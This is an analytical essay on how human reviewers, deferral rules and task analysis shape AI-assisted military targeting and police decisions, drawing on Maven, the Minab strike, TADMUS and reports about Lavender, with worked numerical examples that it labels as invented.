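| Original example | 2% | 50% | 5% | 10 | 49 | 4.9 |
| Reviewer more reluctant to object | 2% | 25% | 1% | 5 | 10 | 2 |
| Better software, original reviewer | 0.2% | 50% | 5% | 1 | 50 | 50 |
| Better software, reluctant reviewer | 0.2% | 25% | 1% | 0.5 | 10 | 20 |
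| Reviewer uses the same faulty source | 2% | 5% | 5% | 1 | 49 | 49 |

Which reviewer is better depends on how much worse a wrong action is than a wrong rejection, ignoring the time and effort of the review itself. With software that is wrong 2% of the time, the stricter reviewer catches five more errors than the reluctant one and rejects 39 more correct recommendations. The stricter reviewer is preferable if a wrong action is more than about eight times as bad as a wrong rejection. When the software recommends killing someone, it is hard to argue that the ratio should be lower than that, at least if a rejected strike can wait. A force that reprimands officers for slowing down the list pushes them to act like the reluctant reviewer, even if it doesn't intend to.

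The model uses the average harm per error, but real cases vary. A reviewer who catches only a few errors may catch the worst ones, such as a strike on a hospital, and so prevent more harm than an estimate based on the average would show. The reviewer may also prevent less, if the obvious errors are minor and the disastrous ones look normal.

### Why the reviewer needs different evidence

The last row of the table describes a reviewer who consults the same faulty database as the software, as people apparently did before the Minab strike. This reviewer still rejects 5% of recommendations, but wrong and correct ones look alike in the database, so the review works no better than rejecting 5% at random. The rejections include about one error and 49 correct recommendations.

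More often, the software and the reviewer will share only some of their sources. If the software makes 20 errors in 1,000 recommendations and 16 of them come from a shared database, the reviewer has a realistic chance of catching only the other four. A reviewer who catches half of those finds two of the 20 errors.

Adding reviewers helps little when they all rely on the same evidence. Two people who each miss half of the errors, for unrelated reasons, will together miss a quarter. If both rely on the same outdated record, they will together miss nearly all the errors that come from it, and the commander will see two approvals instead of one. Checking the record against independent evidence can reveal those errors.

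People can also make the same errors as a machine even when they use different data. In some experiments in Romeo and Conti's review, people followed AI when it agreed with what they already believed, but showed no general tendency to follow it. In an experiment by Alon-Barkat and Busuioc on renewing teachers' contracts, participants were more inclined to dismiss a low-scoring teacher with a Moroccan-sounding name than one with a Dutch name and a similar score. Selten and colleagues found that Dutch police officers followed recommendations that matched their professional judgement.

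An officer who rejects a surprising recommendation isn't following the machine blindly, which is partly reassuring. But this kind of check lets through errors that the officer finds plausible. If an algorithm wrongly flags more people from one ethnic group, and the officer already expects more offenders in that group, the officer will tend to accept the errors that most need catching.

A reviewer's confidence cannot replace outside evidence. In a study by Ong and colleagues, clinicians worked through difficult eye cases with and without a conversational AI. With the AI, they felt more confident and found the work easier, even when it led them to change a right answer to a wrong one. According to *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support*, the rise in confidence was unjustified in about a third of cases. When an officer says that a recommendation "looked right", the recommendation itself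 may have caused that confidence.

### How much does the person contribute?

The review model asks whether a person improves the outcome. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, ask how much of the outcome depends on the person at all. Their measure uses entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty in information theory. A certain outcome has an entropy of zero, and a fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit. The person's share of responsibility is

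(entropy of the outcome once the machine's part is known) ÷ (entropy of the outcome).

The share is 0% if the machine's output determines what will happen, and 100% if knowing the output doesn't help an observer predict it at all.

Suppose the software in the original example screens 2,000 buildings and recommends striking 1,000 of them. The reviewer rejects 59 recommendations, 10 wrong and 49 correct, and never adds a building, so forces strike 941 of the 2,000. Someone who knows only that total has almost one bit of uncertainty about whether any given building will be struck. For someone who also knows the software's recommendation, a building off the list is certain to be spared, and one on the list has a 94.1% chance of being struck, which leaves 0.32 bits of uncertainty. The average over both groups is 0.16 bits, so the reviewer's share of the decision is about 16%, even though every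 strike needed the reviewer's approval.

Douer and Meyer found that the human share is often low even when people hold major functions. Their measure supports the complaint that "a human in the loop" can mean very little. But it measures influence, which can be bad. A reviewer who rejected 59 recommendations at random would also score 16%, and one who examined every building carefully and rightly approved the whole list would score zero.

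The result also depends on which cases officials count. If they count only the 1,000 recommended buildings, the software's output is the same for every building, so it explains none of the difference between the buildings that forces strike and those they spare, and the same formula gives a human share of 100%. Anyone who quotes such a figure should say whether it includes the cases that the software filtered out.

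*Operator Responsibility for Outcomes* (2019) presents its application of the model as a proof of concept and leaves more complex automation for later work. For now, the measure is probably most useful for identifying human roles that may exist in name only and deserve a closer look.

### Do people and AI do better together?

In experiments, a person and an AI working together usually do better than the person alone but worse than the stronger of the two alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined over 300 results from more than 100 experimental studies. On average, the pair scored 0.23 standard deviations (Hedges' *g*) below the better of the person and the AI (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39 below).

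In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated their earlier analysis for generative AI, such as language models. They used 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of them in the earlier analysis. People working with AI beat people working alone by 0.53. In the 171 results that also tested the AI alone, the pair still did worse than the better of the two, by 0.35 (0.18 to 0.52), even though the AI was more capable.

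AI agents did the searching, reading and data extraction for this second analysis. The researchers checked 30 papers at each of three stages, which they acknowledge is a small audit, so the exact figures call for some caution. Results also varied greatly between experiments. But two largely separate bodies of research agree, which makes the overall pattern hard to dismiss.

The 2024 analysis applies better to a face search because it covered mostly older kinds of AI, while the 2026 analysis excluded simple predictive models and classifiers. The 2026 analysis would apply to an analyst who asks a chatbot about a ship's cargo. Neither analysis establishes what happens in a command post, where people are more practised than most study volunteers and the consequences are real.

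In the 2024 analysis, combinations of a person and an AI tended to do better than either alone when the person was the better of the two, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. Based on the review model, this may be partly because a reviewer of accurate software has few errors to fix and many correct recommendations to spoil. In the original example, the software alone is right in 980 of 1,000 cases. The reviewer fixes 10 errors but spoils 49 correct recommendations, so accuracy falls from 98.0% to 94.1%. If the software were wrong 20% of the time, the same reviewer would fix 100 errors and spoil 40 correct recommendations, and accuracy would rise from 80% to 86%.

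Armed forces can have good reason to keep a human reviewer even when the software is more accurate alone, because accuracy counts a wrongly postponed strike and a strike that kills a family as one error each. The reviewer who lowers accuracy from 98.0% to 94.1% is still worth having if a wrong strike is, say, 50 times as bad as a wrong rejection and reviews take few resources. An experiment that scores only accuracy would still count the reviewer and software together as a failure.

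The person and the AI may do better still if they divide the work instead of both judging every case. Vaccaro and colleagues found in 2026 that pairs that divided the work in some way, such as by handling different parts of a task, performed better relative to their stronger member than pairs that didn't. They caution that this comparison can't establish cause, because the experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways.

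Dividing work between software and a human examiner could be more accurate than relying on either alone. Suppose that half of a set of images are clear and half are blurred. The software is right on 90% of the clear images and 60% of the blurred ones, or 75% overall, while the examiner is right on 80% of each. If the software keeps the clear images and passes the blurred ones to the examiner, a rule known as deferral, together they are right on 85%. This gain depends on the software recognising which images are blurred, but an outdated record about a building has no such visible flaw.

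## Which decisions most need AI support?

AI support is most valuable where people face many decisions, some of their mistakes do serious harm, and software can help them decide better. Starting from a product that can rank or summarise and then looking for a use for it risks speeding up a part of the job that people already do well.

### Finding the hard judgements

Cognitive task analysis is a family of methods for working out what people have to notice, know and judge to do a job. For a task that a job description might list as "confirm the target's identity", researchers would use these methods to find out how an experienced analyst tells a barracks from a school, what makes the analyst suspicious, and what a beginner would overlook.

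Experts often struggle to answer such questions in general terms, because they no longer notice much of what they do. The critical decision method asks them about one real incident instead. Klein, Calderwood and MacGregor (1989), in *Critical decision method for eliciting knowledge*, designed it for work with high time pressure, a lot of information and changing conditions. The interviewer takes the expert through the same incident several times:

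1. The expert describes a difficult case in which their own judgement mattered.
2. They build a timeline together and mark each point where the expert could reasonably have done something else.
3. At each of these points, the interviewer asks what the expert noticed, what it meant to them, and what information they lacked.
4. The interviewer asks what would have changed the decision, and what someone less experienced might have done.

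The interviews produce a list of hard judgements and the information missing from each. For a strike on a building, part of the list might look like this:

| Hard judgement | Evidence to hand | What may be missing | Possible support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the building still military? | A database entry and an old image | A recent image; other analysts' notes | Linked databases; software that compares images |
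| Are civilians inside? | A few minutes of drone video | What happens there at other times | Software that searches weeks of video |
| Can the strike wait? | A report that the target may move | How old and how reliable the report is | The date and source beside each claim |

Several of these remedies don't need AI. For example, an ordinary link between two programs could have carried the analyst's 2019 note about the school in Minab to the target database. That is a good reason to do the analysis before choosing a tool.

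The method depends on memory, and people who know how an incident ended may remember the warning signs as clearer than they were. It also misses errors that nobody noticed, such as when an analyst mistook a school for a barracks and never found out. An agency could find some of these errors by checking a random sample of routine decisions against newer evidence.

### What the US Navy did after Vincennes

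The US Navy followed roughly this approach after the cruiser Vincennes shot down an airliner in 1988. Its Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS) programme studied a ship's commanding officer and tactical action officer, who together direct the ship's defence. *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system* (Morrison, Kelly and colleagues, 1996) describes the task analysis and the display based on it.

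When these officers were working out what was happening, 87% of their exchanges of information involved matching events to patterns they already knew, and 12% involved building a story to explain the evidence. When they chose what to do, they recognised a suitable tactic from the rules of engagement 94% of the time. They rarely worked out a new strategy, which is the task that software for inventing and comparing plans would have supported.

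Simulator tests showed where experienced officers needed more help. They confused similar track numbers, such as 7003 and 7033, and misremembered whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. Some kept their first assessment of a threat whatever they learned later. Hutchins, Kelly and Morrison report in *Decision Support for Tactical Decision Making Under Stress* that most recorded errors were failures to do something required, such as taking defensive measures.

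The designers built an aid for each of these problems:

| Difficulty | Aid |
|---|---|
| Remembering what an aircraft had been doing | A graph of its altitude and range over time, with the reach of its weapons and the ship's |
| Keeping track of required actions | Bars showing the earliest and latest point at which each action would work |
| Sticking to a first impression | The evidence for and against the current assessment, and the assumptions behind it |
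| Fixing on one aircraft and missing others | A list of contacts in order of priority, with alerts |

The researchers preferred to show officers the situation and the reasons for concern, instead of only telling them what to do. An officer who sees just the word "engage" has to work out why. Officers had also said they wanted the raw data when deciding whether to fire. The display still assessed each threat and prompted officers to act, but it let them examine the basis for each assessment and prompt.

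Eight expert teams tested an early version of the new display. Each team worked through two crowded, ambiguous scenarios with the display beside their usual equipment, and two with the usual equipment alone. With the display, they identified significantly more of the critical contacts at the early and middle checks, though not at the last one. They were more likely to defend the ship in time against imminent threats, and they spent less time asking each other for basic data. They rated the display's usefulness at 5.97 out of 7.

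The results are encouraging, but eight teams is a small sample, and the test couldn't separate the effects of the individual aids. It also didn't measure how often teams fired on harmless aircraft, the error that prompted the programme.

One aid compared each contact with the typical profile of a threat. It should have suited officers who worked mainly by matching patterns, but they disliked it and didn't use it as intended, so the designers dropped it. The altitude graph supported the same kind of thinking, and officers rated it highly. A task analysis can identify a difficulty, but designers still have to test whether a particular aid relieves it.

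### A rule for comparing candidates

A task analysis will usually turn up more problems than an agency can afford to fix. A simple way to compare them is

value of support = (number of decisions × fall in expected harm per decision) − harm from new errors − cost of use.

Harm here includes the results of doing nothing, such as an enemy missile that nobody stopped. New errors include delays to good decisions and mistakes people make because they trust the software. The burden of use includes the time people spend on its output.

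Two possible uses in targeting are proposing more targets and checking those already planned. Suppose that a force plans 1,000 strikes, and that after its usual review 10 of them would still hit buildings that are no longer military. Each wrong strike does 100 units of harm. Checking software flags six of the ten, along with 50 valid targets. Analysts investigate all 56, cancel the six wrong strikes and carry out the other 50 after a delay that costs one unit each. Each investigation takes staff time worth 0.2 units. Expected harm falls by 0.6 units per planned strike, so the value is

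(1,000 × 0.6) − 50 − 11 = 539.

This could disappear if analysts became complacent. If they stopped looking at targets the software hadn't flagged, and so missed five outdated records they used to catch, the value would fall to 39.

Now suppose that other software proposes 1,000 new targets, 1% of them wrong. Destroying a valid target prevents five units of harm if it is one of the 200 most important, and half a unit if it is one of the other 800. Reviewing each proposal takes the same staff time as before.

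| Use of software | Harm prevented | Harm from errors and delays | Staff time | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checking 1,000 planned strikes | 600 | 50 | 11 | 539 |
| Proposing the 200 best new targets | 990 | 200 | 40 | 750 |
| Proposing the next 800 | 396 | 800 | 160 | −564 |

Proposing targets is the most valuable use in the table for the first 200 targets and the least valuable for the next 800. Stopping at 200 would be worth four times as much as using the full list of 1,000. But the full list still has a positive value of 186, so a force that looked only at the total would think it was worthwhile.

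The numbers are invented, and they leave out civilians who die in strikes on valid targets. Including those deaths would make proposing targets look worse. Deciding how many units a delay or a death is worth also takes moral judgement, which no formula can replace. But the pattern probably holds beyond this example. An extra target tends to be worth less as the list gets longer, while the chance that it is a mistake doesn't fall and may well rise as the evidence gets thinner. Checking avoids this problem because it applies to strikes the force already intends to carry out.

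The rule doesn't always favour checking. If a missile launcher is about to fire on a city, finding it in time could be worth hundreds of units. AI support in targeting is therefore probably best used for finding a small number of urgent, dangerous targets and for rechecking everything already on the list.

### Rechecking targets after Minab

Armed forces seem to have put much less effort into checking for civilians than into finding enemies. Just Security argues that information on civilian harm has been "systematically neglected" while intelligence on adversaries has received massive resources. Old records are a known part of the problem. According to The Decoder, American data on targets in Syria in the mid-2010s was sometimes 10 or 20 years old.

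After the strike on the school in Minab, Palantir worked with US Central Command and the Pentagon office responsible for Maven to revise the software in dozens of ways, according to *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, The Yeshiva World's summary of Bloomberg's reporting from September 2026. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies, and help analysts judge whether a building is military or civilian. The military also added more public information about civilian activity around targets and strengthened the procedures for refreshing planned targets before anyone authorises a strike.

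These changes address the right weakness. The image comparisons that Albergotti described depended on a reviewer first noticing something odd, but software that checks every target for inconsistencies doesn't.

Public sources are also useful because their errors can differ from those in a military database. Some targeting experts told the Los Angeles Times that an automated comparison with services such as Google Maps could flag anomalies for people to review. An enemy could deliberately mislabel an ammunition depot as a school, which is a good reason for the software to refer the case to a person instead of deleting the target. Pentagon officials say Maven doesn't select or remove targets on its own.

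However, Maven still can't correct the official databases. If an analyst cancels a strike but nobody updates the record, the same school could appear on another list next year. Some defence officials and outside experts still worry that outdated intelligence could cause more deadly mistakes.

It is also unclear whether the new checks work. It would help to know how many planned targets the military dropped because of a Maven flag, and how many flags were false. The best test would be to put buildings that are known to have changed use on a practice list and count how many the process catches.

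### The case for speed

Speed matters most when a target is moving or friendly forces are exposed. A launcher that analysts identify an hour late may already have fired. Faster planning can also let a smaller headquarters do the same work, which exposes fewer people to attack.

AI seems to have made targeting much faster. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* calls the more than 1,000 targets struck in the first 24 hours of the Iran war a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven. The journalist Katrina Manson, whose reporting GZERO Media (2026) summarises, says Maven could process about 1,000 targets a day before it included language models and 5,000 afterwards. She also warns that people are losing the ability to cross-check the process because it moves so fast.

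The best-known comparison comes from the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, which developed its use of Maven through a series of exercises. Emelia Probasco reported in 2024 that about 20 people in the corps could match the output of a targeting operation that had needed some 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Even a ratio of 20 to one, instead of 100 to one, would greatly reduce the staff needed.

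But the comparison is between exercises and a real war two decades earlier, when other equipment was also worse, so Maven doesn't explain all of the improvement. It also measures output, not how many of the targets were correct. The corps had set itself a goal of 1,000 good targeting decisions in an hour. With 20 people, that allows 72 seconds of one person's time per decision. This may be enough time to dismiss a duplicate report, but hardly enough to find out what a building is used for.

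The US Air Force has tested using AI to draw up plans for battle managers. In a 2025 trial in its DASH series (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming), AI tools produced ten possible plans in about eight seconds, while human staff took about 16 minutes to produce three. Robert Claude, a Space Force general involved in the work, said not all of the AI's plans were workable. Some of the mistakes were subtle, such as overlooking which sensors work in which weather.

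Later results were better. The Air Force reported that 97% of the plans from the best software were viable and tactically valid, compared with 48% of the plans that people made in about 19 minutes. This large difference suggests that fast plans need not be careless. However, the 97% is for the best of several competing tools, while the human figure apparently covers the teams in general. A fairer test would choose the best tool in one set of scenarios and compare it with people in another. A valid plan may also be a poor choice, and no real enemy was trying to defeat these plans.

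The time saved also depends on how long people take to judge the results. An officer who spends two minutes assessing each of ten plans needs 20 minutes, which is longer than staff took to write three. Officers could assess only the plan the software ranks highest, but then the other nine would be of little use. Generating more plans helps when a shortage of options holds people back. TADMUS found that this was not the problem for ships' officers defending against aircraft. It might be for staff planning a complicated air operation over several hours.

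The Pentagon may have more to gain from using AI in supply than in tactics. Its AI chief, Cameron Stanley, told a conference in September 2026 that it was already "really good" at tactical uses of AI. Harper reports that it was bad at connecting supply data from the battlefield back to procurement to prepare for a war lasting 90 or 180 days. Supply decisions are numerous, and people can often correct a mistaken order for spare parts before it does any damage. By the rule above, these decisions look like strong candidates for AI support, although a shortage of air-defence missiles could be as deadly as a bad strike.

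### When every strike is lawful

Faster targeting could do harm even if the software never made a mistake. Legal scholars Yuval Shany and Yahli Shereshevsky argue that it erodes restraint in war. Their argument, which Shereshevsky summarises, is theoretical and separate from the experiments on Israeli personnel.

The law of war permits armed forces to attack military targets but doesn't oblige them to attack every one. They leave many alone, for moral or practical reasons, or because they don't have the capacity to find and strike them all. Software removes part of this capacity limit. Shereshevsky compares a human process that identifies 100 lawful targets a year with an AI system that identifies 50 a day, or about 18,000 a year. If a force strikes many more targets as a result, the total destruction can rise enormously even when every attack is lawful.

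The law weighs civilian harm one attack at a time. The principle of proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage, but a thousand strikes that each pass this test might together destroy a city.

One reply is that the amount of destruction may not depend on the software. A state determined to destroy a city could do it without AI, as many did in the twentieth century. Shereshevsky himself calls it a major open question whether bitter urban wars would be less destructive without these systems. A military can also run short of bombs and aircraft long before it runs short of targets. In that case, better software might even reduce harm by directing the same number of bombs at more important targets.

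Supporters of speed could also argue that striking more lawful targets early might shorten a war and save lives overall. That might be true of a particular campaign, but the claim needs evidence that striking the extra targets affects the outcome. Striking the 800 minor targets in the earlier example would be unlikely to shorten a war.

The US military introduced an early version of Maven in Somalia in December 2017. Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, found no evidence that Maven had reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) gives the figures from Airwars, a group that monitors civilian harm.

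| | Two years before Maven | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian casualties | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

If deaths per strike had stayed the same, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. So about 35 of the 54 additional deaths correspond to the larger number of strikes, and about 19 to the higher toll per strike. Shany and Shereshevsky worry about the kind of increase that comes from more strikes.

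But the figures don't show that Maven caused either part. Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump designated part of Somalia an area of active hostilities, which loosened the rules for strikes there. The military rarely discloses which strikes used AI, so nobody can compare those with the rest. The Somalia figures are stronger evidence against the claim that Maven made strikes safer than for the claim that it made them more dangerous.

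Shereshevsky suggests stricter rules for strikes that software helps to plan. The law could presume such a strike illegal if expected civilian harm exceeds a fixed threshold, or allow civilian harm only when the target has high value. He acknowledges that someone would have to define high value, and that an enemy might respond by placing more of its soldiers among civilians. A limit that applies only to software-assisted strikes might also encourage a force to return to less accurate methods.

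*The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain* (Summers, 2026) argues for redesigning oversight instead of giving up AI. In British targeting doctrine, a legal adviser considers whether the force could lawfully carry out a strike, and a policy adviser considers whether it should. A lawful strike might still split an alliance or turn a local community against the force.

Keeping that second question separate protects restraint well, but it takes time. If ten policy advisers split 1,000 targets over a twelve-hour day, each would have about seven minutes per target. They would also need to see the campaign as a whole, because the damage that worries Shany and Shereshevsky may not be visible in any one strike.

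### What police investigators want

Police investigators face a large volume of work too, but those in one British study cared more about accuracy than speed. For *Towards User-Centred Design of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Law Enforcement*, Nowack, Alrajeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 12 investigators from three teams at one agency. The investigators described an "enormous" amount of incoming data and wanted to process less of it by hand, partly because some of the material is distressing. One said the existing tools produced many false positives.

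One investigator preferred a slower but more accurate tool, and another wanted it to flag uncertain results. They also wanted it to explain its results and adapt as criminals change their behaviour. These requests suggest that sorting large amounts of material is a strong candidate for AI support, especially if it spares people from looking at disturbing images. The rule above supports this, because the work involves many decisions and each correct result saves time and distress. But a false alert takes time to clear, and a missed file could leave a victim in danger.

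Nowack and colleagues think it very unlikely that such a system will ever be fully automatic. Criminal behaviour, social norms and official guidance keep changing, so they expect investigators to review inputs that the AI may misread, check its output and help it adapt, while technical experts monitor it. Software needs this kind of upkeep, but that doesn't mean a person must check every file. Newer language models can also follow new guidance given as a written instruction, without retraining, which weakens the argument as a prediction of AI's future abilities.

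The study is a better guide to how this agency's tool should work than to which police decisions most need one. The researchers were already developing a system for one type of crime, and they discarded requests outside the project's scope. If an investigator had said that the real problem was a lack of staff, or a database that another force couldn't search, they might have discarded that answer too. Reconstructing a few cases that went wrong, such as a mistaken arrest after a face search, would allow such answers and might show that the detective lacked a phone record.

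## How should judgement be split when time is short?

When time is short, a force can leave more of the decision to software, make its people decide faster, settle some questions in advance, or wait. Designers have mostly worked on the first option and have proposed dividing the work by stage, by workload or case by case. These rules can save a lot of time, but whether people still have a real decision to make depends on how many people the force assigns to the work and what they can find out.

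### Dividing the work by stage

The simplest rule assigns each of the four stages of a decision to either software or people and never changes the assignment. To find the best division, Onnasch and colleagues (2014) combined 18 experiments, each comparing at least two degrees of automation. Within each experiment, they ranked the versions from least to most automated and calculated how well that order matched the order of the results. A correlation of 1 would mean that more automation always went with better performance, and −1 that it always went with worse performance.

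More automation generally improved performance while the software worked (a correlation of 0.51) and worsened it when the software broke down and people had to take over (−0.34). The harm seemed greatest when software moved from analysing information to choosing an action. In the experiments that included this change, the correlation between the degree of automation and performance after a breakdown was −0.90. Onnasch and colleagues think that choosing an action keeps people aware of the situation. They recommend leaving people some part in choosing and carrying out actions wherever their ability to take over matters, though they doubt that any degree of automation is free of risk.

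The −0.90 is weaker evidence than it looks. The individual results show that only two of the six experiments that crossed the line measured performance after a breakdown. Two of the four meta-analysts had worked on both. The participants in most of the 18 experiments were students. A breakdown is also an unusual failure, because the operator has to take over and so knows something is wrong. An operator who receives a recommendation to strike the wrong building has no such warning.

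*Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) studied a task closer to a weapons decision. It compared pilots working by hand, with full automation, and with partial automation, in which a computer located and identified the target but the pilot controlled weapon release. Pilots made the most tracking errors by hand, and they responded faster to a monitoring task under partial automation than under full automation. Having a real decision to make may therefore keep a pilot alert. But the computer had already identified the target, so the faster responses don't show that a pilot would have rejected a wrong target.

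Jamieson and Skraaning question whether such findings can predict performance in complex workplaces, because nobody can deduce how complex systems behave from simpler ones. If they are right, a force can't use these findings to decide how much to automate and has to try out its own arrangement.

A fixed division by stage is probably most useful for keeping people practised and attentive. It protects much less against wrong information. In the accidents described earlier, the problems began before anyone chose an action, and an officer who is free to choose can still strike a school if the analysis is faulty.

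### Shifting work when people are busy

*What to Automate* (Taylor, 2013) attributes many of automation's unexpected drawbacks to designers fixing its type and level in advance. Adaptive automation instead changes the division of work between people and software as conditions change. For example, software might start sorting reports when an analyst falls behind, then return the task when the workload drops.

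*Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) describes a rule for dividing cases between people and AI in which human accuracy varies with the work a person has already done. The rule also sets an upper limit on the share of cases that go to people, to guard against overload, and a lower limit, which could help them stay in practice.

Suppose an analyst gets 5% of cases wrong when fresh and 12% wrong after six hours, while the software gets 8% wrong throughout. If we ignore the time reviews take, the analyst should decide at the start of the shift and the software at the end. Bringing in a fresh analyst after six hours would be better still, but a rule that only divides work between one person and one machine excludes that option.

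A more serious difficulty is that heavy workloads and strange cases often arrive together. A surprise attack produces more reports than usual, and many will be unlike anything in the software's training data. A rule based only on workload would therefore give the software more authority when it is least reliable. It seems safer to let the software handle chores such as translating reports and removing duplicates, so that analysts have more time to decide what a target is.

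In *Losing the Loop*, Annett and Giordano (2026) propose adjusting the machine's autonomy to the mission and the risk as well as the time available. People would be more involved in high-risk decisions, and urgent ones could be more automated, with safeguards. This is sensible for decisions that are only risky or only urgent, but it gives little guidance on a strike that is both.

### Deciding case by case

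Deferral, in which the system passes some cases to a person, allows a finer division. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) traces the research on it to papers from 2018 and 2020. In its simplest form, the rule sends a case to a person when

When time is short, a person should review an AI's decision if the expected harm from AI error is greater than the expected harm from human error plus the value of the time lost to review. Expected harm is the error rate multiplied by the harm an error would cause, and the value of the time lost is the length of the review multiplied by the value of each unit of time.

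Suppose an error does 100 units of harm, the AI is wrong in 8% of cases like this one, the person is wrong in 5%, and a review takes ten minutes.

| | Reviewer's time at 0.2 a minute | Reviewer's time at 0.5 a minute |
|---|---|---|
| AI decides | 8 | 8 |
| Person decides: expected errors | 5 | 5 |
| Person decides: review time | 2 | 5 |
| Person decides: total | 7 | 10 |
| Better choice | Person | AI |

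The two are equal at 0.3 a minute. If an error cost 1,000 units, the person would be the better choice up to 3 a minute, so a small advantage in accuracy can justify an expensive review when mistakes are severe. This holds only if the person is in fact more accurate, and a reviewer who reads the same faulty database as the software may not be, however serious an error would be.

The right penalty for a minute of review depends on what else the reviewer would be doing, and it changes with the queue. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* accounts for this by making the penalty for deferral depend on how congested the reviewers are. In the example with a penalty of 0.2 a minute, each minute that a case spends waiting could add another 0.05. With one ten-minute case ahead of it, sending the case to a person would then carry a total penalty of 7.5, which is still lower than the AI's 8. With three such cases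 ahead, the total would be 8.5, so the AI would decide, even though the case itself is the same.

That may be a good way to handle requests for spare parts. Applied to strikes, it would reduce human scrutiny as the pace of attacks rose, even if no commander had decided to reduce it. The force could add reviewers or slow the list instead, but the formula's output won't include either option unless someone adds it to the formula.

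#### Waiting as a third choice

Another missing option is to wait. In the example where each minute of the reviewer's time counts as a loss of 0.5, the total loss is 8 if the AI decides and 10 if the person does. If a minute will count as only 0.2 tonight, leaving the decision to the person until then gives a loss of 7 plus any harm from the delay, so waiting is the best choice if that harm is less than 1. If a new satellite image will also cut the person's error rate from 5% to 1% by tonight, the loss from waiting falls to 3 plus the harm from delay, and waiting is better than letting the AI decide now if that harm is less than 5.

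Waiting a day to strike a building that has stood in the same place for 20 years probably does little harm. The force can still strike it tomorrow, but it can't undo a strike. If nobody has reviewed such a target in time, the recommendation should therefore lapse or wait. Approving it automatically would mean bombing a building because too few people were available to review it.

The better default is the choice that is easier to put right, which is not always inaction. Failing to intercept a missile is as irreversible as firing at the wrong aircraft. In a domestic violence case, police can withdraw protection later if the danger turns out to be small, but a woman left unprotected may be killed, so the better default is to protect her first and review the decision afterwards.

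#### When the software's confidence is wrong

Deferral also depends on the software's estimate of its chance of error in each case, not just its average error rate. Suppose the software is wrong on 2% of 900 easy cases and 62% of 100 hard ones, or 8% overall. The person is still wrong 5% of the time on both kinds, and reviews cost 2 units each.

| Error rate the software reports | Who decides | Cost per 1,000 cases |
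|---|---|---|
| 8% for every case | Person decides all 1,000 | 7,000 |
| 2% for easy cases, 62% for hard ones | AI decides 900, person decides 100 | 2,500 |
| 2% for every case | AI decides all 1,000 | 8,000 |

Deferral cuts the total by almost two-thirds compared with reviewing everything, provided the software can identify which cases are hard. If it is overconfident about the hard cases, deferral is worse than having a person decide every case, and reviewers have nothing to do because the system never sends them the cases they should see.

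Old records are likely to cause this kind of failure, because an out-of-date database entry does not in itself lower the confidence reported by software that relies on it. A force could therefore send some cases, such as any building without a recent image, to people regardless of the confidence the software reports.

People also need to check cases that the software decides without them. In *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, the modelled system gets feedback only after a person completes a review, so mistakes made with high confidence can stay hidden. Checking 50 randomly chosen high-confidence cases a day, at ten minutes each, would take about eight hours of reviewers' time. If the reported error rate were 2% but the true rate were 8%, the sample would contain about four errors a day on average instead of one. Reviewers would need fresh evidence to recognise them.

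### How many reviewers would it take?

A force that receives 1,000 recommendations a day and spends 20 minutes reviewing each needs 333 person-hours a day, or about 14 reviewers on duty at all hours. If it spends 20 seconds on each, one person could review them all in less than six hours.

Keeping 14 people on duty around the clock takes 42 eight-hour shifts a day, or a staff of about 59 if each person works five days a week. Even that leaves no slack, so recommendations would queue. In a standard queueing model, where recommendations arrive at random and review times vary around an average of 20 minutes, the average wait for a reviewer would be nearly three hours. A fifteenth reviewer would cut it to about 12 minutes, and 17 reviewers to about two.

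Real attacks come in bigger surges than this model assumes, so the waits would be longer. Still, much of the apparent shortage of time may come from having too few trained people. Hiring a few dozen more reviewers would add little to what the United States already spends on Maven.

Finding qualified reviewers may be harder than paying for them. They need training, access to secret sources and enough standing to refuse a senior officer. A force can't produce such people on the first day of a war, so it has to set its review capacity long before it knows how many recommendations it will get.

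### What is known about Lavender

The best-known claims about hurried review concern Lavender, the Israeli system that reportedly identified suspected militants in Gaza. In *‘Lavender’* (April 2024), +972 Magazine published the accounts of six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, who said the software rated almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant and, at its peak, marked 37,000 people as potential targets.

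One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each name, checking only that the target was a man. A strike still required an estimate of the harm to civilians. The officers said the army had checked a random sample of several hundred names by hand, found that 90% were correct, and approved widespread use of the system about two weeks into the war.

If that rate held for all 37,000, Lavender wrongly marked 3,700 people. A check of the target's sex would catch only the women among them. The true number could be higher, because the same officer said that forces attacked people with lower ratings on days without enough targets. Lowering the threshold adds people whom the software classified with lower confidence, so a 90% success rate at one threshold doesn't carry over to a lower one.

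The Israeli military rejects this account. In a statement to the Guardian, the IDF described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources and denied that it was a list of operatives whom forces could attack. Its directives require analysts to examine each target independently. Elliott (2024) points out in *Expedient or Reckless?* that the military hadn't explicitly denied the 20-second reviews. Kahn and colleagues think the reports of such short reviews were probably wrong.

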